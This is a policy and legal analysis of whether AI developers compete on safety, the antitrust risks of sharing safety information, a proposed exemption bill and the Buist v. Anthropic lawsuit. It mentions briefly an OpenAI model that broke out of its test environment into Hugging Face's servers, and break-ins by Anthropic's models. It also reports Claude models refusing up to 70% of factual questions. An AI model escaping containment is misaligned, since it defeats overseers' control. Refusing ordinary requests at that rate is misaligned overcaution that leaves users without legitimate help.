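A buyer has much less to gain personally from paying for protection against an engineered disease or a model that escapes human control. Suppose one careless developer adds 1 in 10,000 to everybody's annual risk of dying. Removing that risk would be worth $1,420 a year to each person at the US government's value of a statistical life. But if the developer has 100 million customers who each account for an equal share of the risk, one customer who switches to a safer developer removes only a hundred-millionth of it, which is worth about a thousandth of a cent a year to that customer. An airline passenger who switches gets the whole reduction in their own risk, which was worth between nine and 50 cents a flight in the earlier examples.

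An altruistic customer would also count the benefit to everyone else, and across eight billion people the same tiny reduction is worth more than $100,000. Selling this kind of safety therefore depends on customers who will act for the sake of others. The Pentagon dispute suggests that some exist, since few of the people who deleted ChatGPT can have expected an autonomous weapon to target them. But they were reacting to a simple story about two companies. Very few customers could say which developer is better prepared for a loss of control, and the experts' grades would help them little.

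A reputation for working to prevent catastrophes could also win business indirectly, if buyers assume that a company worried about extinction will be careful with their data. This is plausible and may be part of why Anthropic's brand appeals to banks and hospitals, but surveys have not separated this effect from those of good products and contracts.

### Would one developer's failure hurt the others?

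Americans distrust AI in general, and their distrust grew in 2026. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up sharply from the year before. Trust in how businesses use AI also fell, after rising for two years. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes.

Gioino blames this partly on Amodei's habit of linking AI with danger. Airlines feared the same negative spillover from safety advertising. Amodei disagrees. He thinks people are disappointed because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. The polls can't settle the question because their questions were about AI as a whole, not about what people had heard from Anthropic.

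Distrust has not stopped people using AI. The share of Ramp's business customers paying for it rose from 50.4% in March to 56.8% in October, a period that included the break-ins. Passengers frightened by an airline can drive or cancel their holiday, but many businesses now see no good substitute for AI. So far, AI developers seem to have lost fewer customers to talk of danger than airlines feared they would lose.

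Customers who see a model fail at a task can try a competitor's model and quickly find out whether it does better. But if a model caused mass deaths, competitors would struggle to prove that theirs could not do the same, and customers or governments might turn against every developer. That risk would give developers a selfish reason to share safety research even with their rivals.

For example, suppose that the industry has revenue of $200 billion a year, that one developer has 40% of the market, and that a disaster at any developer would halve everyone's revenue for a year. That developer discovers a method that would lower a rival's chance of causing a disaster by one percentage point. Sharing the method would save it an expected $400 million, which is 1% of half its $80 billion revenue. It should share the method unless keeping it secret would win customers worth more than $400 million.

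The same numbers imply that developers will spend too little on safety. If a developer finds a method that lowers its own risk by one point, the industry saves $1 billion but the developer saves only $400 million, so it would not spend $600 million to find one. People outside the industry would lose far more in a disaster, and the calculation leaves out their losses.

This argument is weaker for safety research that customers notice. A model that refuses a harmless request is as useless to the customer as one that can't do the task, so a developer that learns to make refusals more accurate can win business by keeping the method to itself. The argument also depends on customers being unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one after a disaster. If one company had ignored obvious warnings, its rivals might gain customers, as an airline's closest competitors sometimes do after it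 has a crash.

### Where the stake is strong

AI developers can win or lose the most business over data protection and reliability. Customers suffer when these fail, and can often test for them or require them in a contract. The same is true of resistance to prompt injection. It should matter more as businesses give AI agents access to their systems, but there is little evidence yet of customers switching because of it. On these kinds of safety, AI developers are more like carmakers, which compete on safety, than like airlines.

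For catastrophic misuse and loss of control, AI developers have no more commercial reason than airlines to compete on safety, and probably less. Customers cannot measure how the leading developers differ on these risks, and would get almost none of the benefit of choosing the safer one. A developer can still gain from a reputation for being principled, as Anthropic did in February. But people can give a company that reputation for taking a public stand on weapons and surveillance without knowing whether it has become any better at preventing a catastrophe.

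## Does competing on safety make it legally riskier for AI developers to share safety information?

If AI developers share their work on the kinds of safety that win customers, such as resistance to prompt injection, a plaintiff could argue that sharing gives them less reason to outdo one another. That argument has some merit for safety techniques but very little for reports of attacks. The legally riskiest information to share is anything that reveals a developer's product plans, and sharing it would be risky even if no developer advertised its safety.

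### What developers share now

Most organised sharing goes through the Frontier Model Forum, which leading American developers founded in July 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share safety information with one another, but Felstead found very few public details about how they do it. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, the Forum has since listed jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) among the flaws developers might report.

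Some important companies are missing from the Forum, which includes neither SpaceXAI nor any startups, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The members are also cautious about discussing distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described large distillation campaigns by Chinese developers. But Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust law had made members careful even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

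In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results, some of which were unflattering. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual reliability, and Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models too willing to help with simulated misuse. The companies tested only models already on the market. Felstead suggests they may have feared that testing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. Publishing the results also made the exercise legally safer, because customers could use them to compare the two companies.

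More than 40 companies initially joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, including Google, which builds competing models. They would look for flaws in their own software and share security information and best practices with one another.

Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket that the project could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. She feared that so many powerful companies might begin to behave alike if they privately exchanged technical information, and that their head start would hurt outsiders. For example, Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors could secure theirs, and CrowdStrike, a large security firm, had access that smaller security firms lacked. A collective decision to shut out competitors can be illegal per se.

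Singh's point about exclusion is stronger than her point about information. Companies in the project would mostly share details of software flaws and their fixes, which is close to the cyber threat information that Congress exempted from antitrust law in 2015. Exclusion would be a serious problem if the partners had a say in who could join. But if Anthropic alone chose the partners, there was no agreement for Section 1 to cover. The partners' head start over many outsiders was also fairly short, because Anthropic widened access in June.

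The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that Chris Lehane disclosed in September 2026 could go further than any of this. Claims Journal quoted him as saying it was better "to try to work together to prioritize safety". The three companies have said little publicly about what they are sharing or what the talks have produced.

### Which information is riskier to share

No well-known court ruling covers exchanges of safety information between AI developers, so the ranking below applies the general law on information exchange. That law depends mainly on what rivals could do with the information.

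| Information | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack reports and most incident reports | Low | They describe attackers and past failures, not prices or products |
| Test methods | Low | Common tests help customers compare models, unless developers design them to keep rivals out |
| Alignment techniques | Moderate | Every developer's models can improve, but the inventor loses an advantage |
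| Test results on unreleased models | High | They show what a rival will soon be able to sell |
| Release plans | Very high | Rivals could use them to avoid competing |

Attack reports are the safest to share because developers learn about attackers they have in common and almost nothing about one another. To catch distillation, for example, they could exchange the network addresses of suspicious accounts, those accounts' behavior patterns, and coded fingerprints of prompts, which let companies spot matches without seeing customers' text. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, wrote in April 2026 that foreign companies were using tens of thousands of accounts to avoid detection.

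Suppose an attacker opens 30 accounts from one server, ten with each of three developers, and each developer blocks a server only after seeing 20 suspicious accounts from it. None of the three would block this server based on its own data, but if they shared the suspicious accounts they had found, they would see all 30 and could block it. They would not have to reveal anything about prices or future models.

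Distillation is still a harder case than an ordinary cyberattack, because developers also have a commercial reason to stop it. A company that copies a model cheaply can undercut the original developer. Meserole testified that distillation had helped reduce the American lead over foreign models from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six. If developers jointly refused to serve certain customers, those customers could accuse the developers of boycotting a competitor. This may explain why the Forum's members found it easier to discuss detecting distillation than countering it.

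Incident reports can also reveal how well an unreleased model performs. During tests in 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an unreleased model did something like this, its developer could reduce the legal risk of reporting it by describing how the model got out of its test environment but not how well it performed.

Shared test methods usually help customers. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) urged the antitrust agencies to treat shared testing methods and incident categories as ordinarily good for competition. Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made an exception for companies that use safety as a pretext for forming a cartel or excluding rivals. Large developers could exclude rivals by agreeing on a test that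 only they could afford to run, then persuading customers to insist on it.

An alignment technique is a method of making a model behave as its developer intends, such as training it to resist prompt injection. Sharing a technique can improve every developer's models, but it can also weaken the incentive to invent the next one. Suppose that a developer could create a technique for $50 million, and that being the only company to have it would bring in an extra $80 million of profit over the following year. If the developer had to share the technique immediately, it would lose the $50 million, so it would not create it. If it could wait nine months, it would first earn about $60 million, which is more than it spent. A group that lets members choose what to share, and when, is therefore less likely to harm competition than one that requires them to share every discovery immediately.

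Sharing test results on an unreleased model is legally riskier because rivals can plan around them. A developer might learn that a competitor's next model is no better at programming than the one the developer already sells. It could postpone its next release, or keep its prices up, without worrying about losing customers. Customers would be worse off even if the two companies never discussed prices.

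Combining the results would hide less about each AI developer than it does about each carmaker in PARTS, because there are few leading AI developers. If three developers pooled their scores on a test of hacking ability, one that scored 20% and saw an average of 40% would know that the other two averaged 50%. It could probably guess which of them had the strong new model. A better option is to give the results to a government body or an independent tester, which could warn other developers about a danger without revealing who found it or how capable the model was. Abbott recommends independent administrators for sensitive exchanges, along with "clean rooms", where a few approved people can examine data without passing it to their commercial colleagues.

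Developers rarely need to know one another's release plans to make their models safer. One possible exception is a limited release to trusted customers, which can delay distillation. Just Security points out that if several companies have comparable models, a foreign developer needs only one to distill, so the companies would have to restrict access together. But companies that exchange release dates are close to agreeing on them, and courts could treat such an agreement as restricting output.

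### When safety is a selling point

AI developers' advertising could help a plaintiff show that the companies compete on safety. For example, the plaintiff could quote Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its rivals on prompt injection. If the developers then shared their best defences, the plaintiff could argue that they had stopped competing over something customers cared about. This argument would be harder to make against airlines for pooling data, because a plaintiff would struggle to show that they had competed on safety.

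But the same advertising could help the developers defend themselves, because rivals can still argue under *Professional Engineers* that cooperation improves their products. If customers choose models partly for their resistance to prompt injection, those customers benefit when every developer's models resist it well.

Protection against an engineered disease is harder to fit into this defence, because most of the people it protects are not customers. Just Security warns that public safety arguments do badly in court even under the rule of reason. But developers win few customers through this kind of protection, so sharing it would do little harm to competition, and a plaintiff has to show such harm before the companies have to justify the sharing. Developers could probably share a technique for preventing catastrophic misuse with less legal risk than one for blocking prompt injection, provided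 they didn't also share details of the products that would use it.

Competition on safety also makes developers less willing to report their own failures. A company that sells itself as careful will hesitate to tell rivals about an embarrassing incident if their sales teams could repeat it to customers. A sharing group can address this by allowing members to use reports only for safety work, as the airlines' programme does. Banning members from criticising one another's safety at all would go much further, and would deprive customers of criticism that can benefit them.

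Marketing creates a separate risk under consumer protection law. If a developer advertised a model as safe while privately telling rivals about serious failures, what it told them could be used as evidence that the advertising was misleading. Airlines face less of this risk because they make fewer such claims.

### Do developers need a waiver?

Lehane is probably right that OpenAI needs no waiver to exchange attack reports or compare test methods. Amodei's request for a narrow waiver makes more sense for coordination on the pace of development, which he thought would need government support. Their positions are compatible if they meant different kinds of cooperation, but Lehane's remarks were broad enough to cover both kinds.

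Felstead is more concerned that legal uncertainty deters companies from sharing information they could lawfully share. A 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Just Security, predicted that without some guidance or legal protection, cautious company lawyers would not allow much communication between ordinary employees of rival developers. A researcher who discovers a flaw in several companies' models may need to warn them quickly, but may be too busy to seek permission if it requires a long legal review.

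Much of the evidence for this comes from developers or from people who want to change the law. Just Security's writers, for example, gave input on a bill to change it. Developers may prefer to blame antitrust law for a reluctance that is partly commercial, and Just Security concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said that if companies could coordinate without legal risk, they would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Computer security firms began sharing threat information in 2014 with only a policy statement to reassure them, which suggests that companies can tolerate some legal uncertainty if they want to share.

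Government officials have been suspicious of the developers' motives. In September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The following month, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to let them slow development together. The administration's term, "moat-digging", means protecting a business from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

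These criticisms are mainly about slowing development, and they don't show that a narrower exemption for attack reports would be harmful. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued that developers already have more room to work together on safety than the dispute suggests. Miller pointed to several existing legal routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

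Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's poll in November 2026 also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One worried that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily. Another noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. A third wanted the government to regulate AI directly, because developers had shown they could not be relied on to prevent the risks themselves.

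The Chamber asked about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Such agreements are legally riskier than exchanging incident reports, so experts who thought existing law could handle a slowdown would probably think the same of incident reports. But some may have opposed the exemption because they didn't want to make slowdowns easier, so the poll doesn't show how they would view a law that protected only information sharing.

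### The missing guidelines

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which companies could consult until the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies did not replace them. They withdrew them partly because the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

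Simply restoring the old guidelines would give the largest developers limited reassurance. In the guidelines, the agencies described "safety zones", meaning collaborations they would not normally challenge. The general zone covered groups whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have far more. The developers might have had a better chance of qualifying under a separate zone for research, which required at least three other independent groups capable of comparable work.

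In February 2026, the agencies asked for public comments on new guidance. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several free-market groups urged them to cover AI. Abbott proposed that the agencies promise not to challenge research ventures, technical standards and some information sharing, as long as the companies did not also agree on prices or output, or exchange sensitive information the work did not require. The Competitive Enterprise Institute also wanted an update to the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats, which is still in force. That statement focuses on information such as internet addresses and the technical traces of attacks, so it is less clear that it covers a new jailbreak or a way of poisoning training data.

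Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) had already argued for a similar statement on AI, reasoning that safety information, like cyber threat data, is technical rather than commercial. This holds for most attack reports but not for test results on unreleased models, so a useful statement would have to distinguish between them.

The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They do not seem to have published a draft since then. Anthropic has been asking for guidance on safety cooperation since June 2023.

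Developers can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Singh thought Anthropic should have requested one for Project Glasswing. The process often takes months, but she noted that the department answered medical suppliers much faster during the Covid-19 pandemic. A letter would suit a permanent sharing programme better than an urgent warning, because the companies could settle the rules in advance and then send warnings as needed.

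Another option is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under this law, courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance but lose a lawsuit pay only the plaintiff's actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. According to Just Security, the law is a poor fit for fast, informal contact between researchers. It might still suit a planned joint testing project between two companies. The law does not protect agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to cover some restrictions that reduce risk.

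### The Banks and Schiff bill

Guidance from federal agencies would not stop customers from suing, or protect developers from claims under state law. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would give developers a defence in court. Schiff and Banks (2026), in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, define six kinds of risk that developers could work on together:

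- theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where it seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
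- unauthorised access to a model that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

Companies could exchange information about these risks, and provide software, staff or other help, as long as they acted in good faith and only to reduce the risks. They could also agree, for the same purpose, to delay or limit a model's development or release, but they would have to give the Justice Department written notice first. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes the notice as a condition of "any coordinated action", but the bill requires it only for delays and limits, so developers could warn one another about an attack without first contacting the government.

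A company that received information would need internal controls to limit how it used that information for other purposes. If sued, the companies would have to prove they qualified for the exemption. The sharing exemption would not cover price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the risks overall, even if the companies had acted in good faith.

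The bill would matter most for sharing test results on unreleased models. A developer could tell a rival that its new model had helped testers design a biological weapon, even though this would reveal information about an upcoming product. Without the exemption, a cautious lawyer might advise against sharing that result.

But the bill would do little for the kinds of safety that developers compete on most. It would not cover ordinary reliability, privacy or the protection of children, and it would cover prompt injection only when an attack could lead to one of the listed dangers.

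Safety marketing could also make the exemption harder to use. The bill allows no more than an "insubstantial part" of an action to have another purpose. If a developer shared a technique partly to promote itself as the industry's safety leader, a plaintiff could argue that the sharing did not qualify. The recipient would face a similar problem if it used the technique to make its product more attractive to customers. A court might accept that better sales were only a side effect, but the developer would have to prove it.

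Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the bill, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were not on the sponsors' list of supporters. The sponsors said the exemption would also cover sharing through the Frontier Model Forum.

Supporters have tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In June, Bob Latta proposed a similar exemption for the House version (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). In July, Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, according to the Congressional Record.

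Reports in September left it unclear whether the defence bill included the proposed antitrust exemption. Claims Journal, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported on September 15 that the proposal had become part of the bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, but its headline said only that they had "sought to add" it. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, so negotiators could add the exemption or drop it.

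## Could AI developers lawfully agree not to compete on safety?

An AI developer can decide on its own to stop comparing its safety with its rivals'. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if the developer makes that decision together with its rivals. So if AI developers began to follow the airline norm, the legality of doing so would depend first on whether they had agreed to it.

### When shared silence is lawful

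The leading case on companies that behave alike is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Congress had opened local phone service to competition in 1996, but the big regional phone companies mostly stayed out of one another's territories. Subscribers sued, alleging a secret agreement. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that similar behaviour alone was not enough for the case to proceed. Plaintiffs must describe a context that raises "a suggestion of a preceding agreement" (quoted in Mondaq's *Court Rejects Traditional "No Set of Facts" Formulation of Conley v. Gibson*). The phone companies had an obvious reason to stay in their own territories, since each was used to a monopoly and expected to struggle as a newcomer elsewhere.

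Companies may also consider how their competitors are likely to react. According to Faegre Drinker's *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007), the Supreme Court had decided by 1954 that parallel action alone does not violate Section 1, even when each firm knows how the others will probably respond.

The subscribers in *Twombly* also quoted the head of the phone company Qwest, who had said that competing in a neighbour's territory might earn "a quick dollar" but that this "doesn't make it right." That sounds a lot like the airline etiquette Robert Crandall complained about in 1991, when he said the industry thought it "not nice" to discuss maintenance. The Court was not persuaded that the Qwest remark pointed to an agreement, partly because the same executive had also said that such competition made no business sense. An executive can call a kind of competition improper without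 admitting to an agreement.

The airline norm would probably pass this test, because each large airline has its own commercial reasons to keep quiet about safety. Small airlines, which have less to lose, have sometimes spoken up, which fits independent decisions better than an agreement.

The trade association's role is more awkward, because its members are competitors and courts can treat a rule it imposes on them as an agreement between them. Bill Jackman of the Air Transport Association came close to endorsing the norm in 1989, but he was describing the members' opinions, and there is no sign that the association required silence or punished anyone for breaking it. The association would have faced a much greater legal risk if it had asked each airline to promise not to criticise the others.

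AI developers would find the same silence harder to explain. Anthropic believes its reputation for safety wins it business. If it stopped comparing its safety with competitors' in the same month as OpenAI and Google, a plaintiff could ask why it would give up an advantage unless it expected the others to do the same. Courts treat conduct against a company's own interest as a possible sign of agreement. Anthropic might have good reasons to cite, such as the break-ins by its models in 2026 or the accusation that its safety branding was misleading. Its legal risk would be lower if it could show that it decided alone.

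### Agreeing not to make comparisons

Suppose instead that the developers openly agreed to stop claiming to be safer than one another. The closest Supreme Court case concerns the California Dental Association. According to Wiggin, the association had about 19,000 members, roughly three-quarters of the dentists practising in the state. Its code of ethics prohibited false or misleading advertising, but the association applied the code much more broadly. The Federalist Society's *Narrow Victory For Dentists In Supreme Court has Limited Significance* lists some of the phrases the association objected to, including "low prices" and promises of gentle care or punctual service. The association could censure, suspend or expel members who persisted.

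Quimbee's *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* explains that the association defended its limits on quality claims by arguing that patients couldn't easily verify them, so they were likely to mislead. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) thought the association was suppressing truthful advertising, but it treated price and quality claims differently. In a separate opinion in the case, published by the FTC (1996), one commissioner agreed that a complete ban on price advertising would be illegal per se, but that limits on other advertising required the rule of reason.

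An appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's decision after a "quick look", a shortened version of the rule of reason for conduct whose harm is obvious. In *California Dental Ass'n v Federal Trade Comm'n* (1999), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices decided that the harm was not obvious enough for a quick look and called for an analysis suited to the case. Patients struggle to judge a dentist's work, so limits on claims that nobody can check might improve competition or have no effect on it.

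The Court sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether the dentists' rules were lawful. In 2000, after examining the evidence more fully, the appeals court concluded that the agency had not proved that the rules harmed competition overall, and told it to dismiss the case. The dentists won because the evidence against them was too weak, so another association could lose if a plaintiff brought better evidence.

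Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the harm was clear. If a dentist can't tell parents that she is gentle with children, being gentle will do less to attract patients, so she has less reason to be gentle. Similarly, an AI developer that can't tell customers its model is harder to trick could have less reason to spend money making it so.

How much the dentists' victory would help AI developers depends on which claims the developers agreed to give up. "Best-aligned" is a bit like "gentle care", since customers have no good way to check it, but an independent tester can check a score on a prompt injection test by repeating the test. An agreement to publish the evidence behind every comparison would be fairly easy to defend, and might make comparisons more useful. A ban on all comparisons would be much harder to defend. The Federal Trade Commission said in a 1979 policy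 statement that it encourages advertisers to compare themselves with named rivals, and that industry bodies should not restrain truthful comparisons.

An agreement among AI developers would also be more worrying than the one among dentists. A patient in California could choose among thousands of practices, and about a quarter of dentists did not belong to the association. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. If three of them agreed to stay silent about safety, a plaintiff might not need much evidence to show that customers were harmed.

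The developers' reason for the agreement would matter too. Airlines feared that talk of danger would put people off flying, and AI developers might have the same worry about AI, but a court would probably reject that justification. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers that wanted to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers would misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the dentists were assuming that buyers would choose badly if they had information they wanted. Companies that agreed to keep quiet for fear of alarming customers would have to justify the agreement to a court, although an airline that made the same decision alone would not.

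Some advertising agreements are illegal per se. In 1995 a federal appeals court struck down an agreement between former law partners in Indiana not to advertise in each other's areas, because it divided up their clients. A promise not to criticise a rival's safety would not normally divide customers, since each developer could still advertise to everyone. Courts would therefore probably use the rule of reason, and the outcome would be uncertain.

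### Agreeing not to be safer

The law is much harsher on companies that agree not to improve their products. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment for cars. They had allegedly shared their patents without charging royalties, limited publicity about their research, and agreed to install new devices only on a date that suited all of them. For example, the government said they could have equipped cars nationwide with a device that reduced engine fumes for the 1962 model year, but had agreed to wait until 1963 outside California.

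The companies denied wrongdoing and settled later that year. The settlement barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and from exchanging confidential technical information about them, and required them to license existing patents free of charge. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case is a weak precedent, but it shows how a programme for sharing safety technology can go wrong. Free access to each other's patents might have spread good devices faster, but no company gains anything by inventing first if all of them must share their inventions and wait for the slowest member before using them.

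The European Commission went further in July 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for breaking European competition law. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A car that uses more of the liquid can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the three companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each could then be confident that its rivals would not clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

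The Commission had never before punished a cartel purely for restricting technical development. The companies had not fixed prices, and the case did not depend on whether the cars exceeded legal emission limits. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation had been acceptable, such as standardising the opening through which drivers filled the tank and discussing quality standards for the liquid.

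AI developers could make the same kind of agreement about jailbreaks. Suppose regulators required every model to resist at least 90% of the attacks in a standard test, and three developers knew how to resist 97%. If they agreed to stop at 90%, more than three times as many attacks would succeed as at 97%, although all three developers would be obeying the regulation. An agreement that every developer would resist at least 95% would be far easier to defend, because each could still try to do better. The developers would also have to consider European law, since they sell their models in Europe and an exemption from Congress would not protect them there.

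The people most harmed by such an agreement might not be able to sue. After the 1969 case, farmers whose crops had been damaged by smog sought damages from the carmakers. A federal appeals court turned them down in 1973 because they were not part of the market in which competition had allegedly suffered. Similarly, someone who fell ill in an epidemic that a terrorist had planned with an AI model might never have been a customer of the model's developer. Subscribers could more easily bring an antitrust case, even if they had lost much less.

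### Why developers can't argue that competition is dangerous

Many people in AI believe that competition makes the technology more dangerous, because each developer fears falling behind if it takes more care. The Supreme Court's 1978 *Professional Engineers* ruling makes this a poor defence for an agreement between rivals. The Court called the engineers' safety argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

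The Court did not deny that cheap engineering could be dangerous, but it held that only Congress could make an exception to the law, so the engineers would have to ask Congress for one rather than rely on their code of ethics. Otherwise judges would have to decide which industries should compete, and they have neither the expertise nor the mandate to do that.

The ruling left some room for professional rules that help competition work, such as a rule against deceptive bids, which would help customers choose an engineer. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body for AI developers, comparable to the American Medical Association, could use that room to adopt an ethical standard that prohibits its members from building unsafe AI. Courts might apply the rule of reason if the standard did not directly affect prices or output and if it corrected a market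 failure, such as customers' inability to judge safety. The paper calls this argument plausible but does not predict that the standard would survive the rule of reason. A standard that stopped members from building a profitable model would also be hard to distinguish from a limit on output.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might also be more sympathetic to AI developers than it was to the engineers because the worst risks from AI are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers. That is a reason for Congress to treat AI differently, but it is less clear that it allows a court to, since dangerous bridges also kill people who never hired an engineer.

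### Buist v. Anthropic

A lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026 could test some of these arguments. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four subscribers to AI chatbots accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers throughout the United States, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

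The plaintiffs rely on public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. According to Stan, they say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support the same day. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and these replies as acceptance. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

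The plaintiffs use the companies' caution about antitrust law against them. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a waiver. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. Stan reports that the plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. This argument could discourage other companies from asking publicly whether their plans are legal. But a company may ask for a waiver because it has not yet agreed to anything and wants permission first.

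The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to the companies' requests for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026). They give up little by not objecting, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961, even when the lobbying is for a law that would reduce competition.

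The case is stronger than *Twombly* in one way, since the plaintiffs can point to statements about acting together. *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) may also help them. In that case, the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. The letter named every recipient, so each distributor knew that the others had received it. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court found an agreement even without proof that they had discussed it.

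But those distributors received specific demands and changed their terms to meet them. Praise for an essay is much vaguer, so to show an agreement, the subscribers would probably need evidence of what each company had promised to do. They would also have to show that they had lost something. Because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after the alleged agreement, they would have to argue that subscribers would otherwise have had something even better. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, announced in November, does not supply the missing evidence either. Anthropic presented the delay as its own decision, and the subscribers say they support it, although they might now argue that Anthropic was carrying out its side of a deal.

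None of the four companies immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment when it reported the lawsuit on September 19. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. A judge could dismiss the case, as in *Twombly*, before the plaintiffs can see internal documents.

Losing could be expensive for the defendants, because successful antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If ten million subscribers had each overpaid by $2 a month for a year, they would have lost $240 million and could claim $720 million. Any one defendant could have to pay the whole sum.

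Even if the subscribers lose, the Federal Trade Commission could object to a public invitation that nobody accepted. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, which had signaled on a call with stock analysts that it would end a price war if its only major rival did the same. Similarly, Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner." The resemblance is limited because Valassis wanted higher prices, while Anthropic was openly discussing public policy and wanted the government involved.

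### Slower models and quieter advertising

An agreement to slow AI development is legally riskier than an agreement to drop safety comparisons, because it limits what customers can buy and courts could hold it illegal per se. Dropping safety comparisons leaves every model on sale and reduces only what customers know about the models.

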